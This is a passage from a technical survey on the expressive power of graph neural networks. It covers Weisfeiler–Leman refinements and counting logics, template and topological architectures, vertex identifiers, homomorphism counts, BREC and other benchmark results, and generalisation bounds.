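For k = 2 and one free variable, this guarded logic is close to graded modal logic, but more variables let a formula compare vertices reached by different routes. Chen and Ternovska (2026), in *An Algebraic Characterization of Local Weisfeiler–Leman*, found the refinement that matches it. For any two positions i and j of a k-tuple, a round records the colour of the tuple with its j-th entry copied into position i, and the multiset of colours obtained by putting each neighbour of the j-th entry into position i in turn. Two k-tuples share a colour after r rounds exactly when they satisfy the same guarded formulas with k variables and depth at most r. As in oblivious k-WL, refining k-tuples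 corresponds to using k variables in the logic.

Three variables are enough to express "x lies on a four-cycle":

∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃z ( E(y,z) ∧ ¬(x = z) ∧ ∃≥2 y ( E(x,y) ∧ E(y,z) ) ) ).

The innermost quantifier leaves x and z free although they need not be adjacent, which is not allowed in the edge-based logic. The formula can therefore distinguish a vertex of a four-cycle from a vertex of an eight-cycle.

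For fixed k, each round looks up on the order of nᵏ⁻¹m colours, but the refinement stores nᵏ. For k = 3, this takes more memory than 2-WL, which captures all of C³. The benefit is an exact logical description of local refinement. An algorithm that used less memory would have to avoid storing colours for most of the tuples.

### Cells and templates

Topological networks take as input a *combinatorial complex*, which generalizes a graph. It contains vertices and larger cells, each with a rank, such as edges of rank 1 and faces of rank 2. A cell receives messages from the cells on its boundary, the cells whose boundary it belongs to, and cells of its own rank that meet it in a smaller cell or lie with it in a larger one. A message between cells of the same rank depends on both the sender and the cell that connects them.

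A round therefore gathers information about pairs of cells. The refinement that Akbari and colleagues define for k-tuples, k-CCWL, tries every pair of cells in every position. The corresponding logic, TC_(k+2), has k + 2 variables and a quantifier for "there are at least N pairs (x,y) such that". Two nested counting quantifiers can replace this pair quantifier, so using it reduces quantifier depth but not the number of variables. In the corresponding game, Spoiler moves two pebble pairs at once. For k = 1, the refinement corresponds to a guarded fragment of TC₃.

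On complexes with only vertices and edges, k-CCWL has the same power as k-WL, so any gain comes from the larger cells. If preprocessing adds a face for every triangle, the two triangles get two faces and the six-cycle gets none, which already distinguishes them. With N cells, k-CCWL uses memory of order N² or Nᵏ, whichever is larger, and time of order Nᵏ⁺² per round.

Template networks keep the vectors on the vertices but change what a layer aggregates. In *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, Luo and Virtema (2026) define a template as a small rooted graph that requires some pairs of vertices to be edges and can require others to be non-edges. To update a vertex v, a layer finds every way to place the template in the graph with its root on v and no two template vertices on the same vertex, then aggregates the vectors at the vertices it covers. A template with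 a single edge gives ordinary message passing. A triangle template has two placements at each vertex of a triangle, one for each order of the other two vertices, and none in a six-cycle.

The matching logic adds an operator to graded modal logic for each template T:

⟨T⟩≥j ( φ₁, …, φ_s ),

The logic has operators for statements of the form "there are at least j placements of the template T in which the first non-root vertex satisfies φ₁, the second φ₂, and so on". Vertices share a colour after ℓ rounds of the template refinement exactly when they satisfy the same formulas with at most ℓ nested operators. Luo and Virtema also proved a uniform version, in which individual template networks compute exactly the properties that this logic expresses if aggregation treats all multiplicities above some fixed number as equal. For any architecture that fits the template scheme, the matching refinement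 and logic therefore follow without a new proof.

By the index count, templates with at most t vertices cannot make a network more expressive than (t − 1)-WL or, equivalently, C^t. The running time depends on the number of template placements. If no vertex has more than d neighbours, a connected template has at most d^(t−1) placements at each vertex.

The table compares orders of magnitude for fixed k and t:

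| Network or refinement | What carries a vector or colour | Logic | Memory | Time per layer or round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | Vertices | C² | n + m | n + m |
| Tuple networks | k-tuples | C^k | nᵏ | nᵏ |
| Pairs with matrix multiplication | Pairs | C³ | n² | n³ |
| Edge-based | Ordered edges | Between C² and C³ | m | αm |
| Local k-WL | k-tuples | Guarded part of C^k | nᵏ | nᵏ⁻¹m |
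| Topological (k-CCWL, k ≥ 2) | k-tuples of cells | TC_(k+2) | Nᵏ | Nᵏ⁺² |
| Connected templates | Vertices | Graded template logic, within C^t | n + m | At most n · d^(t−1) |

### Vertex identifiers and random features

Unique vertex identifiers can take a network beyond the colour-refinement bound, but its answer may then depend on how the vertices are numbered. In January 2026, Soeteman and colleagues asked what a network can compute if it must give the same answer for every choice of distinct identifiers. They call such a network *key-invariant*, and it accepts a vertex if its output at that vertex is positive.

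With identifiers, a network that aggregates by maximum can detect whether a node v has at least two neighbours, which no such network can do without them. It subtracts the smallest identifier among the neighbours of v from the largest, and the result is positive exactly when v has at least two neighbours. With ReLU alone, this does not extend to "at least two red neighbours". Adding the sigmoid makes it possible, because the sigmoid maps all identifiers into the range from 0 to 1, and the network can then give neighbours that are not red a value outside that range.

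For networks with sums, continuity is the main obstacle. Suppose a key-invariant network built from continuous functions accepts the vertices of a triangle with identifiers a, b and c. If the vertices of a six-cycle have identifiers a, b, c, a, b, c in order, colour refinement cannot separate them from those of the triangle, so the network gives them the same positive outputs. The identifiers can then be changed slightly so that all six differ, and by continuity the outputs stay positive. The network therefore accepts the vertices of the six-cycle, so it cannot compute "x lies on a triangle".

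The argument fails in the other direction, because an output of exactly 0 counts as a rejection and a slight change can make it positive. Take a triangle with one red vertex and a six-cycle with two opposite red vertices, and let u be a vertex that is not red. Colour refinement gives u the same colour in both graphs. A network can output the absolute difference between the identifiers of u's red neighbour and the red vertex reached from u in two steps. The output is 0 in the triangle, where these are the same vertex, but in the six-cycle they are different vertices.

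Soeteman and colleagues proved that identifiers help continuous networks only in this borderline case. If the output must never be 0, identifiers add nothing, whether the network takes sums or maxima. With sums and arbitrary functions, which may have jumps, key-invariant networks can compute every property that depends only on the part of the graph within some fixed distance of the vertex. With maxima, they cannot compute whether a vertex has an even number of neighbours, even if arbitrary functions are allowed.

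Networks with continuous functions regain the full power of sums if any two identifiers differ by at least some fixed amount, as numbers stored with fixed precision do. It is not known whether arbitrary real identifiers help networks with sums and ReLU at all. Training also has to find a key-invariant network, and key-invariance is undecidable for networks with maxima and piecewise-linear functions that may be discontinuous.

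Random real numbers are distinct with probability 1, so they can serve as identifiers, and a key-invariant network that uses them almost surely gives the right answer. But networks with random features do not have to be key-invariant. They only need to be right for most draws, so they can express more than the results for key-invariant networks suggest.

### Homomorphism counts as a second yardstick

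A *homomorphism* from a pattern F to a graph G maps the vertices of F to vertices of G so that every edge of F maps to an edge of G. Different vertices of F may map to the same vertex of G. A triangle has 12 homomorphisms to the two triangles, six to each, and none to the six-cycle.

László Lovász proved that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when every pattern graph has the same number of homomorphisms to both. Counting homomorphisms from only some patterns gives a weaker test. Zdeněk Dvořák, and later Dell, Grohe and Rattan, showed that k-WL fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when the counts are equal for all patterns of treewidth at most k. *The expressive power of kth-order invariant graph networks* (2020) gives the same theorem in the oblivious convention, where k-WL corresponds to treewidth at most k − 1 and to the logic C^k.

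For k = 1 the connected patterns are trees, and their counts follow the rounds of colour refinement. Let hom(F,v) be the number of homomorphisms that send the root of a tree F to v. If the branches at the root are F₁, …, F_s, then

hom(F,v) = ( Σ_{w ∈ N(v)} hom(F₁,w) ) · … · ( Σ_{w ∈ N(v)} hom(F_s,w) ).

By induction, the colour of v after r rounds determines this number for every tree of height at most r. Every sum has two terms in both the six-cycle and the two triangles, so a tree with t vertices has 6 · 2^(t−1) homomorphisms to each graph.

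The two six-vertex trees from the proof for C², A and B, illustrate the role of depth. They have the same degrees, so every tree of height 1 has the same number of homomorphisms to both. The path with four vertices, which has height 2 when rooted at an inner vertex, has 36 homomorphisms to A and 38 to B. This matches refinement, which first distinguishes A from B in round 2.

Fluck, Seppelt and Spitzer treat the general case in *Going deep and going wide*. Two graphs satisfy the same C^k sentences of depth at most q exactly when they have equal counts for every pattern that has one tree decomposition with both at most k vertices per bag and at most q different vertices in the bags along any branch from the root.

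Homomorphism counts also help place architectures between the levels of k-WL. Barceló and colleagues show that their edge-based refinement detects any difference in the counts of *chordal* patterns of treewidth at most 2, meaning patterns in which every cycle of length four or more has a chord. The four-cycle, which has treewidth 2 but no chord, has 64 homomorphisms to the graph made of two disjoint four-cycles and 48 to the eight-cycle, but the edge-based refinement cannot distinguish these two graphs.

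### How large a separating pattern must be

Some networks take the counts of chosen patterns as additional vertex labels. For this to replace k-WL, the patterns would have to be small. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth (2026), in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability*, proved that they can be enormous. For every k ≥ 3 and all large n, there are two graphs with order n vertices that k-WL distinguishes, but every pattern of treewidth at most k with different counts has at least

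2^Ω(n^(k/2))

vertices. The best previous lower bound was of order n^(k/2), and an upper bound by Seppelt is 2^O(n^(k+1)).

The older bound came from the number of rounds, which limits only the depth of a decomposition. The compressed Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs used to prove it cannot give a stronger bound, because a single long grid with order n^(k/2) vertices already separates them. Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth instead connect two long grids by crossings, where the contradiction in the parity equations can move from one grid to the other. A decomposition of a separating pattern must branch at every crossing to follow both possibilities, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the grids.

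This result depends on the limit on treewidth. Without it, every pair of non-isomorphic graphs with n vertices each has some pattern with at most n vertices that separates them, but no general polynomial-time method is known for counting homomorphisms from patterns of unbounded treewidth.

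## Whether the bound matters on real data

Most of the graph pairs in the previous sections that colour refinement cannot distinguish were constructed to show its limits. Such pairs are rare in common benchmark datasets, where message-passing networks usually make errors for other reasons. Extra distinguishing power helps when the answer depends on a pattern that message passing cannot count, but more power than the task needs can make predictions worse.

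### How many benchmark graphs colour refinement separates

In *What Expressivity Theory Misses*, Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2025) examined seven common datasets and counted the graphs whose colour histogram differs from that of every non-isomorphic graph in the same dataset. These made up 100% of the graphs in six datasets, which cover molecules, proteins and Reddit discussions, and more than 99.99% in the seventh, the full ZINC collection of molecules.

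The earlier paper *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) gives the figures for each round on eleven datasets. It also gives an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy a classifier can reach if it sees only the histograms. Such a classifier must give the same answer for all graphs with the same histogram, so it does best by choosing their most common label.

| Dataset | Graphs | Identified after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Accuracy ceiling after round 3 |
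|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 32.32% | 92.68% | 96.34% | 100% |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 94.18% | 99.47% | 100% | 99.83% |
| NCI109 | 4,127 | 94.91% | 99.40% | 100% | 99.88% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.73% |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.98% |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88.60% |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.27% |

In the other four datasets, one round identifies every graph, so the ceiling is 100%. Even without vertex labels, the ceiling for the molecules in NCI1 is 85.21% after one round and 99.22% after two.

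The low ceilings for the IMDB datasets come from duplicate graphs. Only 19% of the graphs in IMDB-M have no isomorphic copy in the dataset, and copies can have different labels. Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, calculated the ceiling for a perfect isomorphism test and got the same 63.27%, so a more powerful network could not raise it.

Colour refinement never separates some pairs of real molecules. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) gives the example of decalin, whose carbon atoms form two six-cycles sharing an edge, and bicyclopentyl, whose carbon atoms form two five-cycles joined by an edge. Each skeleton has two adjacent vertices of degree 3, four vertices next to those, and four more further out, and refinement never splits these three classes.

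Trained networks can stay far below the ceilings even on the graphs they are fitted to. Zopf fitted one-layer models to each dataset. On COLLAB, where the ceiling after one round is 97.98%, a multilayer perceptron given the colour histogram reached 97.92%, but GIN only 76.18%. On NCI109, the perceptron reached 99.69% and GIN 88.08%. The histograms contained enough information for the perceptron's accuracy, but training did not produce a GIN that used it.

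### Almost all random graphs

Babai, Erdős and Selkow proved that colour refinement identifies almost all graphs on n numbered vertices. According to *Logical complexity of graphs*, they showed that if one of these graphs is chosen uniformly at random, two rounds give every vertex its own colour with probability more than 1 − n^(−1/7) for large n. Babai and Kučera showed that with three rounds the probability of failure is below 2^(−cn) for some constant c > 0.

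One round cannot give every vertex its own colour, because too many vertices share a degree. With 10,000 vertices, nearly all degrees lie within 200 of the average, so nearly all the vertices share only about 400 different degrees. A round-2 colour records how many neighbours a vertex has of each degree, and two vertices are very unlikely to agree on all those counts. Since the colouring is stable after round 2, a C² sentence of depth 4 identifies the graph.

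Sparser random graphs behave similarly. *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024) shows that colour refinement gives a canonical labelling with high probability unless the edge probability is of order 1/n, which keeps the average degree constant as n grows. Even then, only connected components with a single cycle can prevent it from doing so. *Canonical labeling of sparse random graphs* (2024) gives an O(n log n)-time algorithm for this remaining case.

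Regular graphs are the standard counterexample, but marking a single vertex can remove the difficulty. *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (Zhukovskii, 2026) considers random d-regular graphs in which both d and n − d grow with n. It shows that refinement from any initial colouring with at least two colours gives every vertex its own colour with high probability.

Benchmark graphs do not come from coin flips, as Subramonian and colleagues point out, so these theorems do not by themselves explain the measurements.

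### Trained networks on the BREC benchmark

Because ordinary datasets contain so few hard pairs, researchers test distinguishing power on artificial datasets. The BREC benchmark (Wang and Zhang, 2024) has 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs that colour refinement cannot distinguish, including 140 pairs of regular graphs and 100 based on the Cai-Fürer-Immerman construction.

*Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) describes the standard BREC protocol, which trains a separate network for each pair of graphs on renumbered copies of the two. To pass, the network must give outputs that differ clearly between the two graphs but hardly at all between copies of the same one. A BREC score therefore counts the pairs that some trained network can distinguish, rather than measuring what one fixed network computes on all graphs.

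Training can reach the theoretical limit on the BREC pairs. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector for every ordered pair of vertices, and its two extensions keep one for every triple and every quadruple, respectively. The three versions can distinguish no more than 2-WL, 3-WL and 4-WL respectively, and on BREC each distinguished exactly the same pairs as the corresponding algorithm.

| Test or network | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | Cai-Fürer-Immerman (100) | Total (400) |
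|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge-based network | 59 | 48 | 60 | 0 | 167 |
| Pair network with matrix multiplication | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
| 2-WL and FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| Four graph invariants | 60 | 120 | 100 | 12 | 292 |
| 2-WL on the line graph | 60 | 139 | 100 | 60 | 359 |
| 3-WL and FloydNet on triples | | | | | 380 |
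| 4-WL and FloydNet on quadruples | | | | | 399 |

The pair network of Maron and colleagues has the same power as 2-WL in theory, but it misses 37 pairs that 2-WL distinguishes, all of them Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs. FloydNet has the same theoretical limit and misses none of them, so that limit does not explain the shortfall. The edge-based network of Barceló and colleagues distinguishes no Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs, but it comes within two pairs of 2-WL's count on regular graphs and uses much less computation. I²-GNN, which runs message passing on marked subgraphs, performed best of the 23 networks in the original BREC study.

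The line graph of G has one vertex for each edge of G, and two vertices are joined if their edges share an end. 2-WL on the line graph compares pairs of edges of G, which can involve four vertices of G. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler–Leman* (2026) reports that this distinguishes all except one of the regular pairs but no more Cai-Fürer-Immerman pairs than ordinary 2-WL.

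A high score does not require learning. The four invariants in the table, taken from *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026), are numbers computed once for each graph, such as its radius and the average time a random walk takes to travel between two vertices and back. A network's high score can also come mostly from extra input. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a single message-passing layer separates most BREC pairs if the edges carry suitable distances computed from the whole graph.

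### Whether more distinguishing power improves prediction

Two models with the same distinguishing power can differ in accuracy. Von Moos and colleagues found that their set of four invariants distinguishes the same 292 BREC pairs as their full collection, but predicts less well on real data. They tested both sets on 26 datasets with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. As a baseline they used features summed over neighbourhoods, which imitate message passing without training. Colour refinement limits what these features can distinguish, as it does for message passing.

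On QM9, a collection of small molecules, adding the full set of invariants improved predictions considerably. On two other molecular datasets, BBBP and PCQM4Mv2, neighbourhood sums helped but the invariants added almost nothing. On BACE, adding up the vertex and edge features without any message passing did as well as using everything. Gains from invariants are also hard to attribute, because an invariant may make a property easier to learn even if the baseline already separates the graphs.

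A controlled experiment by Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, avoids this problem because the rule behind the labels is known. They generated 3,000 random graphs and labelled each one by whether its total number of triangles and four-cycles was above or below the median. The networks in the table are in order of increasing power:

| Network | Test accuracy |
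|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| With triangle counts as extra features | 86.6% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| With counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Local network on pairs | 85.4% |
| Local network on pairs, folklore version | 84.5% |

Every network fitted the training graphs with more than 99% accuracy. Even plain message passing could do this, because colour refinement distinguishes almost all random graphs and a network can then memorise their labels. On new graphs, the network with exactly the relevant counts did best. The most powerful network did slightly worse than plain message passing, although it had to learn from examples what the others received as input.

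When the target is itself a pattern count, a stronger architecture like FloydNet can help without such features. Yu and colleagues trained networks to count several kinds of cycles. On counts for whole graphs and single vertices, the average error was between 0.146 and 0.600 for message passing and at most 0.001 for FloydNet.

One might also expect more power to help with predicting missing edges. In a six-cycle all vertices are interchangeable, so a network that gives each vertex a vector and then compares two vectors cannot tell a pair of opposite vertices from a pair two steps apart. *Bridging Theory and Practice in Link Representation with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a measure of how common such cases are in a dataset.

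On ZINC, networks with built-in handling of rings outperform plain message passing. Kemper and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter routes these networks provide for information about rings. They reject the explanation that the networks' designers often give, greater distinguishing power, because colour refinement already separates almost all graphs in ZINC.

### Colour classes and the VC dimension

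Distinguishing power also plays a part in the theory of generalisation, which describes when a model that fits its training data will do well on new data. The *VC dimension* of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. If it is small compared with the number of training examples, a good fit on those examples guarantees good predictions on new ones from the same source.

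*WL meet VC* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, shows that the VC dimension of message-passing GNNs with L layers, on graphs with at most n vertices, equals the largest number of such graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can distinguish from one another.

The upper bound holds because layers match refinement rounds, so an L-layer network must give the same answer for two graphs whose colour histograms are equal after round L. The lower bound comes from a largest set of graphs that refinement distinguishes. A wide enough network can compute the colours of these graphs, and a final perceptron can recognise each histogram and return any desired answer for it.

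There are seven unlabelled graphs with one to three vertices. A network with no layers before the readout can use only the number of vertices, so the VC dimension is 3. Adding one layer lets it also use the degrees, which distinguish all seven graphs, so the VC dimension rises to 7. For large n, three rounds distinguish almost all graphs with n vertices, so the VC dimension grows exponentially in n². Benchmark datasets have a few thousand graphs, far too few for this theorem to guarantee anything about predictions.

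Later bounds use other quantities. According to the *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the bound depends on the number of bits in the weights when graphs can have any size. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) gives a bound that is quadratic in the total number of colours over all rounds. More colours raise this bound, but they also mean that the training set contains more distinct graphs. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025) finds a trade-off between distinguishing power and generalisation using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels.

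All these bounds measure what networks could fit, regardless of what the labels mean. When Maskey and colleagues randomized increasing shares of the labels in three molecular datasets, the networks still fitted the training data, but their errors on test graphs rose sharply.

### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

Colour refinement shows only whether two graphs' colour histograms differ. Subramonian and colleagues object that this ignores how similar the graphs are. Removing one edge from a six-cycle gives a path, which refinement distinguishes from the cycle in round 1. Turning the six-cycle into two triangles takes four edge changes, two removals and two additions, but refinement cannot distinguish the two graphs.

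The test also does not depend on the task. Subramonian and colleagues grouped the graphs in several benchmarks by their histograms and found that the groups were almost independent of the labels. Even when every graph has its own histogram, a network still has to learn which graphs belong together. In almost all of their datasets, the vectors that GIN learned reflected the labels better than the refinement colours did, which suggests that training discards many distinctions.

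One reply is to replace the yes-or-no answer with a distance. The *Tree Mover's Distance* of Chuang and Jegelka unfolds each vertex into the tree that colour refinement implicitly compares, and measures how much it costs to turn one graph's trees into the other's. Maskey and colleagues extended it to stronger refinements. They proved that the outputs of a network with bounded weights differ by at most a constant times this distance, and derived a bound of the form

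test error ≤ training error + complexity term + C · ξ.

The complexity term shrinks as the training set grows, C is a constant, and ξ is the largest distance from any test graph to the nearest training graph. A stronger refinement also counts differences that are irrelevant to the labels, which can increase ξ and therefore the bound. In experiments with GIN on three molecular datasets, accuracy fell as test graphs became more distant from the training set, as the bound suggests. The bound's values are of order 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁶ for earlier bounds, but they are still useless as guarantees because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

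Kemper and colleagues argue that such distances still ignore the task and the architecture. They propose *message passing complexity*, which is based on a version of colour refinement where messages are lost at random. A message to v survives with probability 1/(d + 1), where d is the degree of v. The complexity of a task is −log p, where p is the probability that the surviving information determines the right answer. It is infinite exactly when no network of the given architecture can give the right answer, so it preserves the impossibility results.

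Suppose a network with five layers must output, at one vertex of a 3-regular graph, the label of a vertex five steps away, and only one path of that length connects the two. All five messages on the path must survive, which has probability p = (1/4)⁵ = 1/1024. A virtual node, which is an extra vertex adjacent to all others, connects the two vertices in two steps. Adding one does not help a network distinguish graphs, and neither does a readout in every layer. In experiments with five layers, however, only the network with a virtual node succeeded at distance 5.

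Networks with many layers can fail in training even when they are expressive enough in theory. In *over-squashing*, information from a rapidly growing neighbourhood has to pass through a few edges and vectors of fixed size, so distant vertices have almost no influence on the result. In *over-smoothing*, repeated mixing with neighbours makes the vectors of different vertices increasingly similar. When Kemper and colleagues trained networks to reproduce each vertex's initial label, most became less accurate with every added layer. In practice, most networks of this kind therefore cannot handle graphs that need a linear number of rounds.

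Another reply keeps the yes-or-no test but applies it to a specific task. *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler--Leman* uses pairs of graphs that differ in their number of triangles, four-cycles or four-cliques (sets of four mutually adjacent vertices). If a method cannot distinguish two graphs that differ in their number of one of these patterns, it cannot count that pattern on all graphs.

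2-WL distinguishes the pairs for triangles and four-cycles but not the pair for four-cliques, which consists of the 4×4 rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. Both are strongly regular, with 16 vertices of degree 6, and any two vertices have two common neighbours. The vertices of the rook's graph are the squares of a 4×4 chessboard, and edges join squares in the same row or column. The six neighbours of any square form two triangles, each of which makes a four-clique with the square. In the Shrikhande graph, the six neighbours of any vertex form a six-cycle, so the graph has no four-cliques.

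No C³ sentence can express that a graph contains a four-clique, but a sentence with four variables can, using one for each vertex. A network no more expressive than 2-WL therefore cannot detect four-cliques on all graphs, however much data it trains on, though it may still succeed on a particular dataset. Kemper and colleagues cite work by Pellizzoni and others showing that many real datasets meet conditions under which even plain message passing can count small cycles.
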